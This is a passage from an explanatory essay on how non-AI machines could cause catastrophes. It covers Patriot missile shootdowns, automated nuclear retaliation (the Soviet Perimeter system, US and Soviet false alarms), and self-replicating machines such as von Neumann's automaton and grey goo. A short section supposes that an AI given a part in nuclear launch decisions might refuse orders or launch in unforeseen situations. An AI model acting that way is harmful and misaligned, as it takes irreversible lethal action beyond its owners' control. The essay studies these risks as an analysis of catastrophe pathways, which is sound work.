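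Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and later wrote *Army of None*, worries more about what happens after a weapon's first mistake. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) compares weapons by their damage potential, the harm a weapon could do before a person regains control. If somebody has to approve every shot, that person can stop after the first bad one. An autonomous weapon may keep repeating the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or targets.

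Scharre also argues that every weapon with the same software may have the same flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but different soldiers make different ones, so a whole army is unlikely to mistake the same thing for an enemy at the same moment. Identical machines could all make that mistake at once. In the formula above, N is usually close to one for human errors, but a shared flaw could make it as large as the number of weapons in the fleet.

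### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them using rules about features such as speed, height and flight path. The system can then recommend a launch to the crew or, in automatic mode, launch a missile unless they intervene. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

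The first was a British Tornado returning to base on 23 March. A battery near the Kuwaiti border fired at it and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The rules for that class were broad because they had to cover many missiles. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal and identified the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it had little outside information to check the classification against.

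The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the screen showed a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the officer in charge ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

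In the first case, people made the final decision and got it wrong because they trusted the machine. In the second, a person gave an order without realising how the machine would respond. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes much of the problem to uncritical trust in automation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, argues that crews had in effect handed control to the system while they were still sitting at its screens.

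The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. During the main fighting, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because many batteries could detect many of those flights, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, which made even a very rare error likely to happen.

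### A runaway gun and deaths in factories

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than ten others. An army spokesman said the gun, which was computerised, seemed to have jammed before it opened fire. Newspapers and technology magazines were soon writing about a robot cannon. Writers on autonomous weapons still cite the case, often as a software failure.

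According to press reports of its findings, however, the official inquiry blamed a mechanical fault. If that is right, the gun did not select a target at all, so Lohatlha is weak evidence about autonomy and better evidence about capability and speed. A twin-barrelled gun of this type can fire about 18 shells a second, so a fault lasting only a few seconds can kill many people before the crew can react.

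Factory robots have no weapons, but they show how a strong machine with a simple program can kill people by accident. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne searched federal records of workplace deaths by keyword and found 41 that involved robots, or between one and two a year. Most of the robots were fixed in place. Usually, a robot moving under its own power struck someone, often during maintenance. The true figure may be higher, because a keyword search misses deaths where the record does not mention a robot.

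In November 2023 a robot in a South Korean vegetable-sorting plant grabbed a man who was checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The robot was built to lift boxes of peppers and had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. The danger is similar to that of a mine, because a machine that grips whatever is in a certain place will also grip a person standing there.

Industrial robots cause few deaths in the United States, considering that hundreds of thousands of them work there and they could easily kill anyone within reach. However, they can reach only a few metres, and factories put fences around them. They also need mains electricity, which people can cut off.

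### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why some technologies keep having accidents that nobody intended or foresaw. He developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), starting from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. It depends on two properties of a system:

- *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.
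- *Tight coupling* means that each step follows quickly from the one before, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anybody can work out what is happening.

Perrow argued that in a system that is both highly complex and tightly coupled, small faults that would be harmless separately will eventually combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help much, because every new device is another part that can interact with the rest. The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management, since operators need freedom to improvise in a complex system, but everyone must follow strict procedures immediately in a tightly coupled one.

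The loss of the Tornado fits this account well. A broad classification rule, a failed transponder, missing communications and a crew with the wrong training all contributed. A working transponder would probably have saved the aircraft however the computer classified its flight path, and a better link to other units might have too. The coupling was tight because the system was built for real anti-radiation missiles, which would have left the crew no time to check, and it treated the Tornado the same way.

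The same facts can be read less fatalistically. Each fault was fairly ordinary, and people could have fixed any one of them without redesigning the Patriot. Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" make a similar point against Perrow. They studied places such as aircraft carriers, where constant training and a habit of reporting small errors let crews run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is also difficult to disprove, since complexity and coupling have no agreed measure and plenty of both is easy to find after an accident.

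Perrow's account also doesn't cover every machine that kills without intelligence. A mine has few parts that could interact, and one that kills a farmer twenty years after a war is working as designed. Most deaths from factory robots involve one machine and one person in the wrong place. The account is most useful for large networks of sensors, computers and weapons, and most worrying where the weapons are nuclear.

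### Whether the harm could grow

The main objection to this view is that the harms are too small to count as a catastrophe. The Patriot shootdowns killed three people, the gun at Lohatlha killed nine, and American factory robots killed 41 over a quarter of a century. Mines and unexploded ordnance kill far more, but at the 2025 rate they would take more than 500 years to kill a million people. None of these cases is an uprising either, since mines persist for decades but do not act together, and Patriot batteries, which do work together, did not resist when people changed how they used them.

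The harms also tend to stay small because a machine with fixed rules makes the same mistake in the same circumstances, which lets people learn from the first accident how to avoid a second. Villagers stop using a path once they know there are mines on it, armies change their procedures, and factory owners put up fences. Such precautions often cause terrible hardship, since a family that cannot use its fields may go hungry, but they limit the number of direct deaths.

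Those who hold the view can reply that the scale depends on what each machine controls and how many machines there are. Governments can build simple weapons in huge numbers. Poland has left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and intends to acquire almost 15 million of them, while Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's mines alone would outnumber the deaths needed to count as a catastrophe.

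Having millions of simple weapons would not be enough to kill millions of people, though. A mine explodes only once, when somebody comes near it, and nobody ever comes near most mines. Drones in current wars already travel to their victims, although many still have a pilot. To kill millions of people, the weapons would have to be armed, active and within reach of those people at roughly the same time. Somebody would have to build and deploy them that way, which would take years and be difficult to hide.

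The reply's point about what a machine controls is harder to answer. People adapt to simple machines by learning from accidents, which works only if the early accidents are survivable. The Patriot missile system's crude rule, which uses a few radar readings to decide whether to fire, killed only three people because its missiles were meant for single aircraft. If a similar rule controlled weapons that could destroy cities, its first mistake could be a catastrophe, with no smaller accident to learn from beforehand. The machine wouldn't need to adapt or resist, because the harm would be done before anyone tried to stop it. This probably shouldn't be called an uprising, but it would be an AI-independent pathway. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of weapons this destructive that people already have and could put under a machine's control.

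## Automated nuclear retaliation

A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise nuclear attack has a reason to let a machine order retaliation. The machine could sit deep underground and launch missiles if nuclear bombs had gone off in the country, a rule almost as simple as a landmine's. This rule requires no AI, but one mistake in applying it could kill millions of people within an hour. Automated retaliation is therefore the strongest candidate for a way machines could cause a catastrophe without AI.

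### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, imagined the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The passage, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a hypothetical $10 billion device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off.

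The machine was meant to deter an attack. An attacker may doubt a threat to retaliate, because leaders who have already lost their cities gain little by destroying someone else's. A machine that nobody can stop removes that doubt. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also controllable and not prone to accidents, according to the Hudson Institute, which he later helped to found.

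Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because it was not controllable enough. Any deterrent may fail, and a failure of this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought that putting people in charge would not make the machine acceptable, since no country would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. He had once been wary of discussing the machine in case a colonel drew up a formal requirement for it, but he found that almost everyone rejected it.

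Kahn also described a more ambitious version, in which a computer would follow world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union committed any act on a published list of forbidden ones. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and each side's list would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine. The computer would need something like AI to judge whether a political move had broken a rule, while the one in Kahn's first machine would only have to count explosions.

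### How Perimeter was meant to work

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system that writers often compare to Kahn's machine. Perimeter would have used the country's ordinary missiles rather than a device to end all life, and it was a backup to a procedure that depended on people.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure for responding to a warning of nuclear attack, largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime the launch equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would call the country's leaders, probably including the General Secretary and the defence minister. They could then send a "preliminary command", which enabled the equipment but did not order a launch. Normally they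 would wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

The obvious weakness was that the explosions might kill the leaders while they waited. Perimeter was supposed to cover that case. The main accounts agree on roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leaders activate the system. In Podvig's account, it is the preliminary command that authorises a reserve command post to act.
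2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff. If it can, the decision stays with them.
4. If it has detected explosions and cannot reach anyone, the power to launch passes to a few officers in a bunker.
5. If they use it, command rockets take off and transmit launch orders by radio directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

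A test seems to have taken place on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an R-36M intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. According to Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009), an R-36M could carry eight warheads, each fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Historians disagree about how much the officers in the bunker had to decide. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), said "some junior official" there could strike back. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes officers in the bunker, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) therefore calls the system semi-automatic. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Soviet command systems, was uneasy about "so much automation". He also wrote that radio equipment near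 Moscow could launch almost the whole missile force without human intervention. Podvig replies that missiles could leave their silos without action by the local crews, but that this is different from an automatic decision to launch.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired Soviet general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described something much closer to Kahn's machine. He told the American analyst John Hines in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast) would trigger the "Dead Hand", with no need for anyone to push a button (Hines 1995, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*). When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

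The best evidence against a fully automatic system is a Soviet document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would hardly have written this if such a system already existed. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concluded that the Soviet Union never built one. He now says it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had, but he still thinks the system never operated automatically. The 1985 document probably deserves more weight than General Korobushin's later recollection, although he knew the equipment well.

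Thompson thinks Perimeter made people safer. Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether their radars had detected missiles or a flock of geese, and they could risk waiting if they knew that somebody would retaliate even after their deaths. Perimeter could reassure them in this way even though it couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know about it, which would help to explain why they never told the United States. However, RAND lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war could start. Both may be right, because a backup can reduce the pressure to launch early and also add a new way to launch by mistake.

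Nothing in the sequence requires AI, so there is nothing to replace under the replacement test. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith puts a computer at the center of the system, but a few hand-written rules are enough to check three or four conditions.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nobody knows of a case in which Perimeter came close to launching. Better evidence about mistakes comes from the warning systems that American and Soviet officers used to detect attacks.

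On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same warning appeared at three other command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The warning came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the computers, and its output had somehow got into the live display. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

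Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. Minuteman missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. The alert ended once officers had established that the satellites and radars themselves had detected no launches.

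The false alarms of June 1980 apparently came from a faulty computer chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines were working. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) traces what followed on 3 June. At 2.25 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2.27 the duty controller sent crews to their bombers to start the engines.

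NORAD had detected nothing, and the crews soon shut the engines down, but false numbers kept appearing. One screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, although by then every command post reportedly believed the data were wrong. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. NORAD's engineers then restored the same computer set-up to look for the fault, and on 6 June the error came back. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, as Colonel William Odom of the White House staff reported in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

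During one of these false alarms, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning.

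On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that had entered service only nine months earlier reported one missile launch from the United States, then several more. The initial alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite centre, found no malfunction in the equipment but also no visual confirmation of a launch, and he reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not begin a war with only a few missiles, and that the new system might not be reliable. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

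Many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Other officers would probably have recognised the mistake, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. Even if it had, it would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which did not occur.

### What people added

In all these cases, people compared the alarm with a second source of information. A machine can do this too if its designers require two independent sensors to agree. Petrov's doubts about the wider situation are harder to turn into rules in advance. Someone could program a machine to ignore any attack by fewer than ten missiles, but that rule would not have helped in June 1980, when one display showed 2,020.

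A less famous Soviet error is better evidence for the value of human judgment. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Officers at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not obey it, whereas machines running the same program would all have carried it out.

Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". In June 1980, American officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them to. In his view, the assumptions behind the procedures matter more, such as whether a country plans to ride out the first explosions or launch before them. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom similarly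 argued against launching American missiles quickly on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

### How a small chance adds up

Suppose that serious false alarms occur at an average rate of *L* a year, and that each has a chance *q* of satisfying an automatic launch rule. Mistaken launches then occur at an average rate of *Lq* a year. If the alarms are independent of one another, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *T* years is:

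$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-LqT}$$

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Assumed arrangement | L | Chance that an alarm leads to launch | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 39% |
| The same rule, with a person who refuses nine times in ten | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Stricter automatic rule, no person | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
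| Automatic rule that believes every alarm | 1 | Certain | 63% | Almost 100% |

One serious false alarm a year is not an absurd assumption for the period around 1980. Besides the alarms already described, an American system reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon in October 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers or communications sent false information two or three times a year. Today's rate is probably impossible to estimate from public records.

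The value of *q* is much less certain and depends mostly on the rule. A machine that launched whenever a warning screen showed more than a thousand missiles would have done so in both 1979 and 1980. Kahn's machine and Perimeter would probably not have responded to any of these alarms, because they require their own sensors to detect explosions, and there were none. Even the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed in June 1980 appeared only on a screen. A stricter rule can therefore do more than a fallible person to prevent a mistaken launch. But a country that uses one must absorb the first explosions before it retaliates, which is hard if its missiles might not survive them.

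The formula also assumes that alarms are independent of one another and that their causes don't affect whether the rule or the person fails. The history gives reason to doubt both assumptions. The alarms of June 1980 had a common cause, and an earlier one on 28 May was part of the same chain of events. If one such error triggered a fixed rule, the next would trigger it again. A single accident could also meet several conditions of a rule like Perimeter's, since a nuclear explosion near Moscow would produce light, radiation and overpressure, and might cut communications with the leadership.

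The biggest worry is that false alarms and crises are linked. Leaders would switch on a system like Perimeter when war seemed close, and real missile tests, troop movements or conventional attacks could then confuse the sensors. Officers would also be more likely to believe an alarm, since Petrov's first reason for doubt would no longer apply. If the person refused only half the time when it mattered, the assumed risk over 50 years would be 22% instead of 5%.

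Other departures from the formula would lower the risk. People repair faults after a false alarm, as NORAD did when it changed the format of its messages. Uncertainty about *q* would also lower the risk. Suppose a rule has a one in ten chance of having a flaw that lets through a tenth of all false alarms, and otherwise lets none through. The average *q* is still 1 in 100, but the risk over 50 years is about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the rule has no flaw.

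### A catastrophe without an uprising

If an automatic system launched on a false alarm, machines would have caused the catastrophe in a fairly strong sense. No person would have decided on the launch, and nobody in authority would have wanted it. The sensors, the computer, the command rockets and the missiles would also have acted together.

Such a launch would still not be an uprising, because the machines would not have to overcome any resistance. They would carry out their owners' instructions in a situation the owners had misjudged. In the cartoonist Randall Munroe's scenario of hostile machines, computers lie to the officers who turn the launch keys, but in 1980 a faulty chip caused computers to pass on a wrong number. People would fail to stop the launch mainly because it would be over so quickly. Korobushin told Hines that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch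 site in the Soviet Union.

The fully automatic version of this pathway remains hypothetical, since there is no good evidence that any country has run one. But officers who trusted a false warning and launched on it could cause the same deaths without AI. Podvig thinks nuclear command has the complexity and tight coupling described in Perrow's accident theory, and that operators can therefore catch only some of its failures.

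### What AI would change

AI could make false alarms rarer. A trained model might have distinguished sunlight from a rocket's exhaust in 1983, or detected in 1980 that the number of missiles on the screen did not match the radar data. It could also compare many sources faster than a duty officer can, which would leave more time for the decision.

Training such a model would be difficult, however, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Engineers would have to use simulations, and the false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulation. The model's mistakes might also be harder to recognise. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its assessment.

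More reliable warning systems can also weaken the human check. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new and unreliable, and an officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it. Suppose AI removes nine false alarms in ten, but the person comes to trust it so much that he refuses only one time in ten instead of nine times in ten. With the other assumptions unchanged, the yearly risk falls from 0.1% to only 0.09%, whereas it would have fallen to 0.01% if he had kept refusing as often as before.

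Giving AI a part in the launch decision would be a larger step. A system that could interpret events might refuse an order, as the officers at the Soviet command centres did, where a system following a fixed rule would carry it out. It might also decide to launch in a situation where no simple rule would have applied, and its designers could not list those situations beforehand. AI used elsewhere could also add to the danger. If it helped one country find another's mobile missiles, the second country would have more reason to launch early.

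### Official commitments to human control

Official promises to keep AI out of the launch decision differ from promises to keep a person in it. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in a statement quoted by Podvig that AI "should not be in the loop" on how and when to use a nuclear weapon. Taken literally, his statement would permit a fully automatic machine with hand-written rules.

The US government's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This rules out automatic launch by any technology, and because the commitment includes "informing" those decisions, it also covers the warning stage. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year in a paper for the review conference of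 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the computers that supply the information for that decision. The following month, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision.

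Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president. But in the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use them if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version adds massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia probably still follows the Soviet practice of waiting for confirmation. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

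None of these texts is a treaty, and other countries would find it hard to check compliance, because the difference between a command post that waits for an officer's decision and one that does not may be a single software setting. A government could also technically keep its promise by retaining an officer who has only a few minutes, one screen, and checklist instructions to believe what the screen shows.

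## Machines that copy themselves

Automatic nuclear retaliation could kill millions because each weapon is so powerful. Machines that copied themselves could in principle do as much harm even if each one were weak, because people would only have to build the first one. People who fear self-replication think that numbers alone could overwhelm humanity, even if each copy were stupid.

### Samuel Butler's mechanical kingdom

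Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he predicted that machines would rule people, a prediction Norbert Wiener later discussed. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, Butler had obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony. In the letter, he treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. In his view, usefulness to people determines which kinds of machine survive, as natural selection does among animals. He expected machines to end up keeping people as well-treated domestic animals.

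Butler answered the objection that machines do not breed by arguing that people breed them, and also feed them, repair them and turn their remains into new machines. Machinery already helped to make machinery in 1863, and he thought machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He took the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), arguing that machines can have a reproductive system even if they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs the bumblebee.

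Butler's letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and it is hard to know how much of it he meant. But his account explains how machines could multiply without any of them having a goal, because each owner finds one more machine useful. It also gives a reason for calm, since machines that rely on people to reproduce could not survive a war against them for long. Butler says that if mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals.

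### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. He described it in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and published after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Von Neumann began with the puzzle that living things produce offspring as complicated as they are, while a machine tool makes things simpler than itself. If the same were true of a machine that makes machines, each generation should be simpler than the last, and the line should soon die out.

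Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part. They included rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld and cut, and switches that process signals. The machine itself has four components:

- The *constructor*, A, follows a description of any machine, picks up the parts it needs and assembles them. It uses up the description as it works.
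- The *copier*, B, duplicates descriptions.
- The *controller*, C, switches the other two on in the right order and cuts the finished machine loose.
- The *instructions*, written φ, are a chain of girders. Side pieces along the chain spell out in binary code how to build a particular machine, step by step.

Now suppose that the instructions describe A, B and C themselves. The controller first makes the copier turn the chain into three identical chains. It then starts the constructor, which uses up one chain in building a new A, B and C. Finally, it attaches the second chain to the new machine and leaves the third with the old one. One machine has become two:

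$$(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;2\times\big[(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)\big]$$

The method works because the machine uses its instructions in two ways. The constructor carries them out, and the copier duplicates them link by link without interpreting them. A chain of instructions is easier to copy than a whole machine, whose parts join in every direction, making it hard to keep track of which ones have already been recorded. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) matches the constructor to the ribosomes that build proteins, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the instructions to the DNA.

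None of this requires general intelligence. The controller only starts the other two devices, ties together what they make and cuts it loose, and it would do the same whatever the instructions described. By Legg and Hutter's measure, the whole machine would score close to zero, because it can succeed only in a container full of suitable parts. Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that the parts allow, which the computer scientist Barry McMullin, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, calls "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to build itself.

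A machine with simple logic can still be hard to build. Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could make another as complicated as itself.

Two of his additions affect how dangerous such a machine could be. The instructions can describe an extra device, D, which every copy will then carry, and D could be a weapon. The instructions can also pick up random errors. An error that affects A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile, but one that affects only D is inherited. A population of copies could therefore change in ways nobody planned, although most changes would be failures.

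Von Neumann ignored energy and assumed that the parts already existed. He admitted that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

### Thirty doublings and the missing one per cent

If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time *T*, and all the copies work, then a single machine becomes

$$N = 2^{t/T}$$

machines after a time *t*. Ten doublings give about a thousand machines, twenty give about a million, and thirty give 1,073,741,824. If copying takes a month, there will be a billion machines after two and a half years. Half of them will appear in the last month, and ten months before the end there will be only a thousandth of the final number. People who wait until the problem is obvious will have little time left.

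Real machines also wear out. Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to age or suffer damage after a finite number of copies, but the population still grows, though more slowly, as long as each machine makes more than one working copy before it fails.

Supplies are a much tighter limit. Engineers use the word *closure* for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself. Take a robot that weighs 100 kilograms and can make 99% of its own mass, but needs one kilogram of computer chips and bearings from outside. If *m* is the robot's mass, *c* the share it can make and *S* the mass of outside parts that arrives each year, then

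$$\text{new robots per year} \;\le\; \frac{S}{(1-c)\,m}$$

This formula does not include the time a robot takes to copy itself, because the number of robots can grow no faster than the parts arrive. The table assumes 1,000 tonnes of outside parts a year.

| Share of its mass the robot can make | Outside parts per robot | Most new robots in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 kg | 20,000 |
| 90% | 10 kg | 100,000 |
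| 99% | 1 kg | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.1 kg | 10 million |
| 100% | None | No limit from this cause |

With a closure of 99% and a copying time of one month, the number of robots doubles every month for seventeen months. After that, the supply of parts limits growth to about 83,000 robots a month. By month thirty there are about 1.2 million robots, instead of the billion that continued doubling would produce. Whoever controls the chips and bearings can stop the growth by not delivering them.

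Measuring closure by mass makes it look easier than it is, because lacking a one-gram chip stops a robot as surely as lacking a tonne of steel. Chips are also among the hardest parts to make. According to a passage in Freitas and Merkle's book, a semiconductor plant cannot manufacture itself. Robots could perhaps take chips from existing cars and washing machines, but finding, removing and adapting thousands of different chips is varied, unfamiliar work that requires intelligence.

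### Grey goo

A replicator could avoid the supply problem if it were made of substances available almost everywhere. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of a bacterium that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Some might survive in the wild. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. This danger became known as the grey goo problem.

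Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, brought the idea to a wider public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He feared them more than nuclear weapons. The Register (2000), a technology news site, identified destructive self-replication as his main concern. Joy called it a "dangerous amplifying factor" shared by robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines. He also thought individuals or small groups might manage an attack, since they would need knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials.

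### Freitas's limits on runaway replicators

Within weeks of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to quantify the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" here means the eating of the environment. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed the growth, the descendants of one such device would use up the carbon in every living thing on Earth in about two hours.

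Distance and a shortage of materials would both slow the replicators. If they drifted on the wind from one place, they would need about a month to cover the planet. They could do it in 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced starting points, but a laboratory accident would not provide those. The closure problem would also apply, with sulphur rather than chips as the missing material. Living things contain plenty of carbon, but the nanomachine designs of the time required much more sulphur than living things contain. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

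Heat is the limit he considered most restrictive. Rearranging molecules releases heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. The last round of copying, which converts the remaining half of the biosphere, therefore takes at least

$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - P_{\text{sun}}}$$

E is the heat that round gives off. The first term in the denominator is the rate at which a planet of radius R and surface temperature T radiates heat (ε and σ are constants), and the second is the rate at which heat arrives from the sun. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules. Copying slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would then take about 20 months. If the last round took about twelve days, the average temperature would rise to the boiling point of water, and above that the replicators would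 start to ruin their own food. Machines that gave off a thousandth as much heat could copy themselves much faster for the same warming, but Freitas knew of no such design.

Freitas concluded that people would have time to detect an outbreak and respond. This conclusion is weaker than the calculation, because detection helps only if people have a way to respond, and the defences he described were mostly other nanorobots, which nobody has built either.

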